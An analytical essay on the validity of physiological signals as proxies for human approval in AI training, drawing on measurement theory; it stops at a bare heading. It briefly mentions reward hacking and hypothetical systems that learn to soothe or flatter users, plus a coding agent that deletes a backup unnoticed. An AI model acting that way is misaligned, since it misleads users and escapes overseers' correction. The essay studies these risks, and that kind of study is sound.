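# Measurement validity when physiological proxies stand in for human approval

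## Bodily signals as a substitute for asking people

A physiological proxy is a bodily signal used in place of a person's stated judgement. In AI training, the idea is to record someone's brain activity, heartbeat, skin or face while they watch a system work, and train the system on the recording instead of on a rating. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) describes a growing body of research that treats brain data as supervision for AI in general. *Neuroadaptive AI* (2025), from the German neurotechnology firm Zander Labs, sets out a plan to train AI on decoded brain activity and so capture "not just what humans do, but what drives them". According to a Ukrainian-language news report by Сизов (2026), *Мозкові хвилі стали наступним кроком до фізичного ШІ*, the data company Encord is trying out Zander's headset in a Californian warehouse. A worker pulls blocks from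 a Jenga tower while the headset records brain waves, which Zander hopes to turn into tags for error, intention and surprise. Encord will check whether the tags improve its customers' robots before deciding whether to expand the trial.

The designers of an AI system want approval, meaning a person's considered judgement that what the system did was good. They usually get this judgement by asking people for it.

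### Training on stated judgements

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and scoring the result. For many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer or moving gracefully, nobody can write down the scoring rule. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the rule from human choices instead. People pick the better of two outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. The system then trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, who used human comparisons of short stretches of behaviour to train reward predictors for Atari games and simulated robots. The method became famous later, through its use in language models.

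In the standard form, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the reward model r gives a number to each output y that answers a prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two outputs with equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training shifts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices that people made. In the last step designers usually add a penalty that keeps the system from drifting too far from the model it started as.

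The reward model is important because it replaces the person. It scores every output a system produces in training, which is far more than anyone could read and includes kinds that no rater ever saw. Its score is a proxy reward, and a system can learn to raise it without doing better work (reward hacking).

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that good human preference data takes time and money to collect, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls human feedback inherently noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next. One remedy is to have a language model do the judging. In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) cite three reports in which people disagreed with such AI judges up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. They would rather keep a person involved and reduce that person's work.

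### What the sensors pick up

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage at electrodes on the scalp. The voltages are only millionths of a volt and come mostly from large groups of nerve cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, that are active at the same time. The skull blurs the voltages, so EEG is poor at locating brain activity, although it measures the timing well.

Researchers read the trace in two main ways. The first is to measure how strongly it oscillates at different speeds, conventionally sorted into delta (below about 4 cycles a second), theta (4 to 8), alpha (8 to 13), beta (13 to 30) and gamma (above that). The power in each band over a few seconds gives one number per band and electrode. Alpha power at the back of the head, for instance, rises when people close their eyes. The second is to look at an event-related potential, the brief wave that follows a particular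 event such as a flash or a robot's wrong turn. A single wave is usually too small to distinguish from the ongoing activity, so laboratories average dozens of repetitions until the rest cancels out. A system that has to learn from one reaction to one event can't do this.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures changes in oxygenated and deoxygenated haemoglobin in the blood. A headband shines near-infrared light at two wavelengths through the skin and bone of the forehead, and detectors measure the light that returns. Haemoglobin absorbs the light differently depending on whether it carries oxygen, so the changes can be calculated from the detector readings. Active brain tissue draws in oxygenated blood, which makes fNIRS an indirect and delayed measure of nerve activity. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) puts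 the delay at 5 to 7 seconds. However, fNIRS tolerates movement better than EEG does.

Heart sensors time heartbeats, electrically on the chest or optically at the wrist, to measure heart rate and its variability. Skin sensors pass a weak current between two points, usually on the hand, to measure how well the skin conducts electricity. Sweat makes it conduct better, and the branch of the nervous system that prepares the body for exertion also activates the sweat glands. Heat, exercise, fright and delight all change both measures.

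Facial expressions can be measured in two ways. Electromyography uses electrodes over the muscles used in frowning and smiling, and detects contractions too slight to see. Facial coding uses video. In the best-known scheme, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, a trained observer breaks an expression down into separate movements, such as a lowered brow or raised lip corners, and grades the strength of each. Software now does much of this coding. The coding directly produces a list of movements, and interpreting them as a sign of happiness is a separate step.

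### How a decoder makes a number

Before any of these recordings can serve as a reward, a decoder, which is a trained model, has to turn it into an estimate of a mental state. Santaniello and colleagues built one in an fNIRS experiment with 25 people, who watched or steered a software agent in three settings: a robot arm that moves a block, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. In the watching condition, the agent performed well at first and then began to fail at a random moment. The researchers filtered the blood-oxygen signal and cut it into overlapping windows, generally of 5 to 7 seconds. They summarized each window as 48 numbers, made up of six statistics, including the mean, slope and spread, for each of eight signals. They then labeled each window by how well the agent was doing at the end of it and trained a classifier to predict the label from the 48 numbers.

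When the training and test data included recordings from the same people, the decoder, which classified performance as good or poor, reached F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.72. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a decoder's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. Guessing would have scored 0.50. On people who weren't in the training data, the decoder scored between 0.44 and 0.54, about the same as guessing. Extra training on a fifth of the new person's data raised the scores to between 0.52 and 0.57.

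The weak transfer is a common problem with brain recordings, and better hardware and more data may reduce it. The labels are a separate problem because they came from the agent's behaviour. A lander that crashed was labelled as the worst case, whatever the person wearing the headband thought. The decoder therefore learned to use blood flow to guess how well the agent was doing. The agent's performance has some connection with approval, because people tend to notice a crash, but nobody in the experiment measured that connection.

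The EEG decoder that Harada and Oseki built has a similar gap, though its form is closer to a reward model's. It uses recordings from an earlier dataset, in which twelve people read about 400 sentences from film reviews. For each word, the decoder receives 840 numbers from the EEG and a language model's representation of the word, and it outputs a single score for the text. It trains on pairs with the same logistic rule as an ordinary reward model. It ranked 82.9% of pairs correctly, against 79.3% for a version given only the text and 75.4% for one given the text plus random noise, so the EEG added a few points to a model that was already fairly accurate without it. But the "preferred" text in each pair was the one that the dataset listed as positive, and a reader can recognise a positive review without agreeing with it.

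### Why use the body at all

Bodily signals are attractive partly because a sensor can record continuously, whereas a person gives a rating once, after the fact. People can also guide an agent "without speaking or moving", as *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) puts it, which some users need to do. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) decodes satisfaction from EEG to steer image generation, with the aim of helping people who have lost speech and movement to a disease such as ALS.

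Bodily signals save some effort, but less than they seem to, because someone still has to supply the labels that a decoder learns from, and each new wearer may need a calibration session. Boredom may also weaken the signal, as the researchers suspect happened in the fNIRS study, where participants described the passive lander and Flappy Bird tasks as "boring".

Another argument is that bodily signals are hard to fake. A bored rater can click anything and a polite one may flatter, but people cannot sweat on request. This argument is stronger for blood flow and brain waves than for facial expressions, which people often pose. However, people also cannot revise an involuntary reaction after a second look.

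The most ambitious claim is that the body holds information that ratings lose. Mineault and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, list where this might matter: moral judgements and complex emotions that are hard to label, skills that people cannot explain, the steps by which someone reaches a decision, and inner states that may not match behaviour, such as intent or sycophancy. In their view, brain data would be worth its price either when behaviour cannot reveal the information or when the brain signal delivers more bits per dollar.

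The second case looks poor for wearable sensors. Speech carries about 39 bits a second. In the survey by Mineault and colleagues, ordinary EEG spelling reaches 1.31 bits a second, and fNIRS reaches 0.078, which is fewer than five bits a minute. One EEG method reaches 16.86, but it relies on the brain's response to a flickering stimulus, which is little use for reading opinions. Speech is a high standard, though. One RLHF comparison yields at most one bit, and a rater may need a minute to read two long answers, so even a slow sensor might add something to a session that is happening anyway. But a person who can give a bit by clicking can usually give many more by talking, so the case for a headset depends on whether there is something the person could not or would not say.

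### Donoso's proposal

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) states that idea most explicitly. In its notation, B(t) is everything a person's brain does over time, and A(t) is the person's observable actions, including speech, writing and ratings. Voluntary actions originate in the brain, so A(t) is a projection of B(t) with fewer dimensions. Today's AI models learn from A(t) alone. A brain scan provides B\*(t), an approximation of B(t). Donoso hypothesizes that B\*(t) contains parts of B(t) that never reach A(t), such as a hesitation, a rejected alternative or the confidence behind a choice, and that models could learn from them.

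For alignment with human values the proposal is "reinforcement learning from human brain", or RLHB. Raters would judge outputs as they do now, with their brain activity on record. The system would then train to maximise

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) + α · B_val(x, y) − β · log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here π_θ is the system in training and π_ref is the model it started from. The first term is an ordinary reward model built on ratings, and the last is the usual penalty for drift, weighted by β. The new part is B_val, a number derived from signals in brain regions involved in valuing things, weighted by α. With α at zero, the formula is plain RLHF. Donoso also suggests gentler uses, such as giving more weight to a rating when the brain signal indicates confidence. In every version, the brain data supplements the ratings rather than replacing them.

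B\*(t) is also a projection, made by an instrument, and it may miss the same things that ratings miss. The premise that actions come from the brain, though hard to dispute, therefore supports the argument less than it seems to. What B\*(t) captures depends on the instrument. Donoso expects that adding EEG to a rating session would cost little, but Donoso's own comparison lists EEG as covering the cortex, and the ventral striatum, one of the regions listed for B_val, lies deep in the brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) reaches the whole brain, but it is expensive and requires the rater to lie still inside a scanner. Donoso hopes that software will learn to predict fMRI activity from EEG, which would add another decoder to the chain.

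If the scan does recover something that the rating lacks, some of it will be what the rater felt but had no way to express, and some will be what the rater felt, thought about and decided to ignore. Both are in B(t) but not in A(t), though the rater deliberately left out only the second.

### Signal, mental state, approval, reward

Using bodily signals instead of asking people requires three inferences: from a signal to a mental state, from the mental state to approval, and from approval to a reward that can train a system. A slide by Zander Labs' Gehrke (2026) shows a shorter route, from brain data through mental state detection to AI learning, with no separate step for approval. The shorter route may be enough for a simulator that gets easier when the pilot is overloaded, since the designer cares about the mental state itself, but a reward model needs all three inferences.

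Each inference can fail while the others hold. The step from signal to mental state fails when a decoder mistakes a clenched jaw for concentration, or works for one wearer but not another. Donoso says that inferring a mental process from an active brain region is "not straightforward" but remains valid, with methods to test and improve it. The step from mental state to approval can fail even with a perfect decoder, because a proof that takes effort to follow may be what the reader wanted, and a surprising answer may be the best one. The step from approval to reward can fail because the reward model has to generalize from a limited set of recordings to outputs that nobody has seen. RLHB has this problem with both the ratings and the predicted brain signal.

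The losses also compound. In an invented example, a signal correlates at 0.7 with a mental state, and the state correlates at 0.5 with approval. If both relationships are linear and the signal is linked to approval only through that state, the signal correlates with approval at 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and accounts for about 12% of the variation in it. A sensor that measured the state perfectly would raise the correlation only to 0.5.

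## What human approval is, and what a reaction leaves out

Approval is a considered judgement about a particular thing the system did. The person has reasons for it and would revise it if they learned that those reasons were false. It can also concern consequences that nobody has seen yet. A homeowner who approves of a roof repair in July is judging how the roof will hold up in November.

A momentary reaction may have none of these features. A racing heart has a cause, but the recording does not show what it is. People do not sweat for reasons they could defend or give up. The reaction is usually over before new information arrives, and it can reflect a future leak only if the person already expects one.

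AI researchers speak of preferences more often than of approval. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that a preference can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or an overall judgement in its favour. Only the last is close to approval. The RLHF formula treats all three alike, because a click on the better answer has the same effect on the reward model whichever of the three led to it.

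Several states are easy to confuse with approval because they often accompany it:

| State | What it is | How it can differ from approval |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Enjoying something while it happens | A reader enjoys a flattering reply and still thinks it useless |
| Desire | Feeling drawn towards something | People keep scrolling through a feed they wish they had closed |
| Revealed preference | What a person chooses, which economists treat as a sign of what they prefer | Someone keeps the default setting because changing it is a nuisance |
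| Surprise | Noticing that something did not go as expected | An unexpected result can be excellent or disastrous |
| Ease | How little effort something takes | A summary may read easily because it omits the difficult part |
| Endorsement on reflection | What the person would judge with more time and information | A tenant approves of a lease but would reject it after reading clause 14 |

Endorsement on reflection comes closest. The difference is that approval is a judgement somebody has actually made, after whatever thought they gave it.

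Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct such judgements from their values. In their model, a person evaluates the options by separate standards, weighs the standards against each other where that is possible, and then decides. Applying even one standard can take some work. To judge whether an action was helpful, a person has to figure out what the recipient was trying to do and whether the action got them closer to it. A physiological signal from the first second of a reaction may precede most of this evaluation.

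### Wanting and liking

Pleasure and desire can occur without each other, and either can occur without approval. In the 1980s the dominant theory held that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produces pleasure. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe the experiments that changed their minds. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum, two areas involved in reward, never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued anything. But they still showed the normal facial signs of enjoyment, such as licking their lips, when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without any sign that they liked it more. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, gave milkshakes normal ratings for liking even when they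 were apathetic about them.

Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean the pull that depends on dopamine. Ordinary wanting, as *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains, has a goal that the person could state. People can be unaware of the dopamine-dependent pull. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both were worthless and often insisted that they were trying the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

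*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, which sets out Rolls's theory of motivation, calls the separation between wanting and liking "apparent". In that theory, the same reward, as a goal, explains both the effort to get it and the feeling on getting it, which is an efficient arrangement for evolution. This is a good reason to expect wanting and liking to go together, and *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* also reports that they generally do. But the findings in rats and cocaine users still need an explanation.

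The cocaine study is also a very clear case of behaviour carrying information that people's reports lacked, but that information was about "wanting". The users did not secretly think the dose was good. This matters for Donoso's proposal because the ventral striatum, one of the sources of B_val, contains the nucleus accumbens. If activity there mainly reflects "wanting", a system trained to raise B_val would learn to make its outputs compelling, whether or not users thought them good.

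### Judging one's own reactions

People also notice their own desires and feelings and approve or disapprove of them, which Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, considers central to being a person. Some feelings are more like a twitch than an expression of what the person thinks. Frankfurt grants that a sudden impulse to jump out of a window may reveal something important about the unconscious mind, but he doesn't think the person really wants to jump. A desire also doesn't automatically give someone a reason to act on it. "What it gives him is a problem", namely whether to accept the desire or reject it. An addict who hates the craving has rejected it, and a scan that accurately detected the craving would not show that rejection.

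Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, describes the same gap in milder cases. When someone is annoyed with a colleague, the fact that an incident makes the colleague look bad can seem like a reason to bring it up at a meeting. It may still seem like one even after the person reflects and judges that it isn't.

Paul Christiano, who contributed to the early work on RLHF, based a proposal for AI on reflective judgements. *Abstract approval-direction* defines an approval-directed agent as one that picks the action a that maximises V(a), the degree to which its human operator would consider that action good "upon reflection". Christiano suggested imagining that the operator had a few hours to decide. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* describes the hope that such an agent would not lie to its supervisors because they would not want it to. That argument fails if V(a)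 measures a momentary reaction, because an undetected lie can be very soothing.

Reflection also has limits as a standard. Christiano worried that very long reflection might alter a person's priorities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people's values can change through drift, deliberate effort or adaptation to an oppressive or addictive environment. When this happens, the later preferences are not better informed than the earlier ones. A designer then has to choose which of the person's judgements should count, and more data about the person won't settle that choice.

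### Hard cases

A patient asks an AI system about a scan, and it correctly answers that the shadow is probably a tumour. The patient's heart pounds from fear of the tumour, but a week later, with surgery booked, the patient may think the answer was exactly right. A heart sensor cannot distinguish fear of the news from disapproval of the answer, so a system trained to avoid the pounding would learn to call the shadow harmless.

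A horror film can make the heart pound in a viewer who paid to see it and would pay again. Someone who walked into the wrong screening may react in much the same way but want to leave. A designer can't fix the measure by counting fear as positive in films and negative in medicine, because the same reaction may need to count as approval for one viewer and disapproval for another in the same cinema.

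A chess program might recommend giving up a rook. The player is startled, but studies the position for ten minutes and sees that the move is correct. *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* draws a comparison with the chess program AlphaZero, in which one component quickly proposes a move and a search through possible continuations may then lead to a different one. The player's startle resembles that first guess. A program trained to avoid startling the player would stop suggesting moves that the player could not have found alone, which are the main reason to ask for advice. A weaker player might study the board for an hour and still disapprove, so even a perfect measure of approval would sometimes count against the best move.

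A person's rating and physiological reaction can both be misleading. Suppose an AI system fluently explains how to calculate a drug dose but puts the decimal point in the wrong place. The reader follows easily, feels satisfied and gives a thumbs-up. When a pharmacist points out the mistake, the reader withdraws the approval and can change the rating. But the physiological recording still shows an untroubled reading, and someone has to know to discard it.

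Sometimes there is no reaction to record. If a coding agent deletes the only backup of a database and nobody notices, nobody disapproves and nobody's brain responds to the deletion. In Donoso's notation, the deletion is missing from B(t), so a better scanner would not help. An ordinary rating would also leave it out, unless someone first checked the agent's logs and told the rater. Designers need the judgement the person would make on learning of the deletion.

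### The argument from involuntariness

Some researchers nevertheless regard an involuntary reaction as a truer sign of what people value than their words. Leeuwis, Pistone and colleagues (2021), in *A Sound Prediction*, come close to stating the argument outright. Consumers, they write, are often "unwilling or unable" to express their preferences correctly, and brain research can reveal the true ones. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

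1. People's statements about what they value are often distorted.
2. Involuntary reactions escape the distortion, because people do not control them.
3. A reaction that escapes control shows what the person truly values.
4. So where words and reactions disagree, the reaction is the better guide.

The evidence for distortion is good. *The Consumer Contextual Decision-Making Model* describes experiments in which researchers secretly switched jams after people had chosen, and many failed to notice, even when the flavours were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. People who put the pros and cons of an object into words also made worse decisions, because this cut them off from their gut feelings. But judging jam is mostly a matter of experiencing it, and a gut feeling is much less informative about whether a bridge will hold. Leeuwis and colleagues also count conscious control over a subconscious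 response as a source of bias. That would make the patient's second thoughts about the tumour a distortion, even though those thoughts are the patient's approval.

People cannot deliberately fake a reaction they do not control, but the reaction can still be a poor measure of approval. A knee jerks when a doctor taps it, whatever the patient thinks of the doctor. Layout can also affect where people look. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked people's gaze as they read two AI answers side by side, and the part of an answer that drew most attention depended on whether the answer was on the left or the right. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) recommends error-related potentials (ErrPs), brief EEG responses that follow an event the observer perceives as an error, because people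 produce them automatically and need not interrupt their work. Convenience is a more modest reason to use involuntary signals, and it may hold even if they are no more accurate than what people say.

The weakest step is the inference that an uncontrolled reaction shows what a person truly values. Frankfurt's impulse at the window is a counterexample, although Scanlon offers a better case in favor of the inference. He imagines a husband who has no doubt that his wife's interests matter but has to remind himself to consider her when he makes plans with others. She could reasonably regret this, because people want spontaneous concern from those who love them, and Scanlon concludes that such reactions do belong to a person. Yet a sensor on the husband as he made his plans might detect no concern for her, and anyone who trusted it over his word would be wrong about what he values. The wife also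 cares about the reaction for its own sake, whereas someone who has an AI system check a contract wants the contract checked properly.

The conclusion might hold even without the premise about true values if reactions predicted better. The best evidence comes from market forecasting. Leeuwis and colleagues played 24 song fragments to 30 people and found that the similarity of the listeners' brain activity predicted Spotify streams better than their ratings did. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, used fMRI scans of 37 people to forecast which crowdfunding projects 2,956 internet users would choose to fund. Brain activity accounted for about 25% of the variation, while the scanned people's own choices accounted for 10%. In a similar experiment with online videos, the figures were 22% and less than 1%.

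These successes are in forecasting what a crowd will choose. The crowd's choices were predicted by activity in the nucleus accumbens, which Genevsky and colleagues associate with an early emotional response that people largely share. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which they associate with integrating more personal considerations, predicted an individual's own choices but not the crowd's. On their account, the early response forecasts crowd choices well because it comes before the considerations on which people differ. A measure of whether a particular person approves would have to capture those considerations.

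### Ratings are proxies too

A defender of bodily signals can reply that a rating is also a proxy, since nobody observes approval directly. Polite raters are too generous, hurried ones hardly look, and ignorant ones can't tell which answer is right. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) adds that explicit feedback is "inherently low-bandwidth" and depends on looking back. But people also do much of their considering when they look back.

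Chang and colleagues cite findings that only 1–3% of users leave feedback, that frequent requests for it can make users less satisfied, and that longer answers often score higher. In their own experiment, 59 online workers questioned AI systems about subjects chosen to be unfamiliar. Some barely read the answers. Reward models given only the text predicted the workers' preferences about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Adding data on mouse and eye movements raised accuracy to 64%.

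The reply shows that ratings have no special authority and that an extra signal may be worth having, but it doesn't show that the extra signal is closer to approval. Politeness distorts reactions less than ratings, since a kind rater may wince before clicking five stars. But a reaction is a person's hastiest response, and people don't wince at mistakes they don't know about. Designers can improve a rating by hiding the rater's name, supplying missing facts, allowing more time or asking for reasons, but the last two can't improve a reaction that is already over.

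Many decoders also depend on the ratings they are supposed to improve on. The 64% in the mouse and eye study measures agreement with the workers' stated preferences, so the model learned to predict their clicks, including any made in haste or ignorance. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* also trained its decoder on ratings. Ten people looked at each image for three seconds, marked it "Satisfied" or "Unsatisfied", and immediately judged it again. The best decoder matched their ratings about 81% of the time. But the researchers had excluded every trial where the two ratings disagreed, so the decoder never trained on a case where someone changed their mind.

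## How a signal is shown to measure a mental state

A headset can't be checked against a standard unit of approval, surprise or effort the way a kitchen scale can be checked with a one-kilogram weight. Psychologists have the same problem measuring intelligence and anxiety. They call such an unobservable attribute a construct, and say a measure has construct validity to the degree that it captures its construct and not something else. The theory was developed around written tests, but it applies equally to measurements made with electrodes.

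### Validity without a yardstick

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) starts from the simpler case in which the tester has a criterion. An employer may not care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, but can still check whether a block test predicts a criterion such as later output. Construct validation is needed when no available criterion fully defines the quality the tester wants to measure.

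Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a hypothetical test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a rival explanation is that it measures academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The lack of correlation with class and career aims is as important as the other results, because scores that reflected ambition should have correlated with both.

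Cronbach and Meehl call the expected relationships around a construct its nomological network, and they hold that a construct gets its meaning from its place in that network. Approval already has a modest network. It should fall when a person learns of a hidden mistake and persist through a shock that turns out well. A signal that measures approval should do the same. If it doesn't, the signal, the theory of approval or the experiment may be at fault, and the failed prediction alone won't show which.

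A measure can also become more trustworthy than the criterion that first justified it. People originally judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust the mercury thermometer partly because its readings agreed with what they felt. It then proved better than touch. Different observers got the same reading, samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading every time, and physicists eventually explained why heat makes mercury expand. Cronbach and Meehl call this lifting ourselves by our bootstraps, "but in a legitimate and fruitful way".

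A defender of bodily signals could hope that they will come to correct ratings, as thermometers came to correct touch. This is reasonable for some mental states, such as fatigue, where a good measure might one day justify overruling a driver who insists on being wide awake. But a thermometer can correct touch because heat is distinct from the feeling of heat, whereas approval is the person's considered judgement. A decoder might show that a hasty thumbs-up was careless, but it is hard to see what would justify using it to overrule a judgement the person reached after learning the facts and thinking about them.

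### Agreement with the right things

Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned part of this reasoning into a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate all the measures with one another. Measures of the same trait should agree even when the methods differ (convergent evidence), and measures of different traits should not agree too closely (discriminant evidence). Marsh and colleagues, who are extending the method, note that it is still highly cited.

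One of the oldest examples that Campbell and Fiske found dates from 1934. It compares schoolchildren's ratings of one another with scores on a word-association test. Two of the traits give this matrix:

| | Courtesy, by peers | Honesty, by peers | Courtesy, by word test | Honesty, by word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, by peers | 0.82 | | | |
| Honesty, by peers | 0.74 | 0.80 | | |
| Courtesy, by word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.28 | |
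| Honesty, by word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

The figures on the diagonal show how well each measure agrees with itself. The two measures of courtesy correlate at only 0.13, so they hardly converge. The word test for courtesy correlates slightly better with the peers' ratings of honesty than with their ratings of courtesy. The peers' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlate at 0.74, almost as highly as either set of ratings does with itself. Most likely the children based both ratings on a general opinion of each classmate.

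An apparatus can also make measures of different states correlate. In a 1937 study of rats, measures of hunger and thirst taken with an activity wheel correlated at 0.87, about as high as each measure's correlation with itself on a retest. Much of what the wheel recorded was presumably how much each rat liked to run. A headset that produces separate scores for approval, surprise and effort could have the same fault if all three scores rise whenever the wearer moves. The developer would not notice this fault if they published only the approval score.

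Campbell and Fiske also argue that agreement between very different methods is evidence of validity, while agreement between very similar methods shows only reliability, meaning that the measure is repeatable. When people in the EEG image study rated a picture twice in immediate succession, the match between their answers was evidence of reliability. A decoder that trains on ratings and then predicts more ratings isn't an independent method either, because its designers made it to match ratings. Better evidence would come from something the decoder never trained on, such as whether people undo the action a week later.

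### What a measure leaves out and lets in

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, names two ways a measure can fail. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the measure is too narrow and misses part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when it is too broad and also responds to something else. A history exam that asks only for dates underrepresents knowledge of history. If its questions are also so convoluted that poor readers fail despite knowing the history, its scores contain construct-irrelevant variance as well.

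A reaction recorded in the first second leaves out whatever the person thinks of later, which is underrepresentation. The recorded signal may also change with caffeine, a slammed door or a tight headband, which are sources of construct-irrelevant variance. Better engineering can remove much of this variance, but it does less about underrepresentation because a cleaner recording of the first second still leaves out later thoughts.

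Whether something that affects a score is irrelevant depends on what the score is used for. Messick points out that if a job requires reading as well as subject knowledge, an exam that tests both may predict job performance well, and testing reading is then no longer a flaw. This helps explain how brain activity can forecast crowdfunding and still be a doubtful measure of approval. A forecaster can use any signal that predicts what the crowd will fund, but someone who wants to reward good work needs the score to rise because the work was good.

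Cronbach and Meehl mention a direct way to check what a test measures, which they take from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. Researchers coach some pupils until their scores rise, then look at their schoolwork. The test has some validity as a measure of intellectual functioning if the schoolwork has improved too, and little if only the scores have risen. A reward designer could likewise raise a decoder's output and ask people, after they had time to think, whether they approved of the results any more than before.

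Messick treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted and used, not of the instrument itself. A headset's readings might therefore be valid for easing a pilot's workload but invalid for training a chatbot. Messick also counts the consequences of using a score as evidence about its validity. He treats harm as a validity problem when it comes from a faulty measure, and as a matter of social policy when it follows from an accurate one.

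### Does the state cause the signal?

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that defining validity in terms of nomological networks, uses or consequences makes it far too complicated. They say a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh say more briefly that a test is valid for an attribute if and only if it is true that its scores measure that attribute.

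The two approaches can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose a robot sometimes drops a tray of plates while people watch. The noise of the crash raises their heart rates, and the broken plates make them disapprove. Over a hundred trials, heart rate will correlate with disapproval, perhaps very strongly. On the causal account, heart rate is still not a valid measure of disapproval here, because the noise caused it to rise. Followers of Cronbach and Meehl would seem to have good evidence of validity until someone instructed the robot to drop a tray of empty tins into a skip and saw heart rates rise again, though nobody had reason to disapprove.

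*The end of construct validity* (2009) argues that tying validity to the strength of evidence has absurd consequences. Scientists once claimed to measure phlogiston, a substance that burning things were thought to release. If validity means good evidence for an interpretation, those measures were valid at the time and became invalid when the theory collapsed. It seems more natural to conclude that they never measured anything. *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) replies by separating the validity of a measure from the legitimacy of its construct, and on this view phlogiston was an illegitimate construct. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* gives up the nomological network and treats evaluating theories and validating tests as separate jobs.

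In practice, the causal account of validity and construct validation differ less than the argument suggests. Ramminger and Jacobs observe in *Primacy of theory?* that Cronbach and Meehl and the early Borsboom papers all treat validity as a criterion for successful measurement. The causal account states more clearly what must be true for a signal to measure a mental state, and construct validation offers ways to find out whether it is true.

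The causal account also raises a difficulty peculiar to approval, which can take time to form. The chess player who needed ten minutes to accept the rook sacrifice did not yet approve of it during the first second, so approval cannot have caused anything in a recording of that second. The early signal could still predict the verdict, or share a cause with it. Some approval forms quickly, as when an expert recognises a good move at sight. A signal might therefore measure approval in easy cases but only predict it in hard ones, and a single accuracy figure would not show the difference.

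### One state or many

The psychophysiologists John Cacioppo and Louis Tassinary devised a classification for bodily signals in 1990. Richter and Slade (2017), in *Interpretation of Physiological Indicators of Motivation*, apply it to research on motivation. It depends on whether other states also change the signal, and on whether the relationship holds outside one setting:

| | Other states may change the signal too | Only this state changes the signal |
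|---|---|---|
| In one context | Outcome | Marker |
| Across contexts | Concomitant | Invariant |

In a 2010 experiment, activity in the corrugator, the muscle that pulls the eyebrows together in a frown, rose as a leg exercise got harder. If harder exercise takes more effort, then corrugator activity is an outcome of effort. If it also rose with effort in many other settings, it would be a concomitant. But Cacioppo and colleagues found that it also changes with mood, so it can't be an invariant of effort. It could still be a marker of effort in a restricted setting where neither mood nor any other relevant state affects it.

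Only markers and invariants let an observer infer a mental state directly from a signal, and Richter and Slade knew of none for any motivational state. Part of the reason is logical, because establishing an invariant would mean ruling out an endless list of other psychological states in every context. The work is also dull and hard to fund, since few scientists want to spend a career showing that states such as mindfulness do not affect a signal. As an example of a product that relies on a weaker relationship, Richter and Slade describe a car that slows down when its sensors detect distraction, which might brake because a passenger told the driver a joke.

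Outcomes and concomitants are still useful in a laboratory. If two theories predict different changes in heart activity, an experimenter can decide between them even though many other states also affect the heart, because the experimenter controls the other conditions. Nobody controls those conditions when a person uses an AI assistant at home.

Richter and Slade also show that a vague definition makes validation impossible to finish. Psychologists disagree about whether effort, mental workload and cognitive control are one construct or several. A high correlation between their measures is convergent evidence of validity if they are one construct, but a failure to discriminate between them if they are several. A company that uses "satisfaction", "agreement" and "approval" interchangeably can count almost any correlation as a success.

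### Reasoning backwards from the brain
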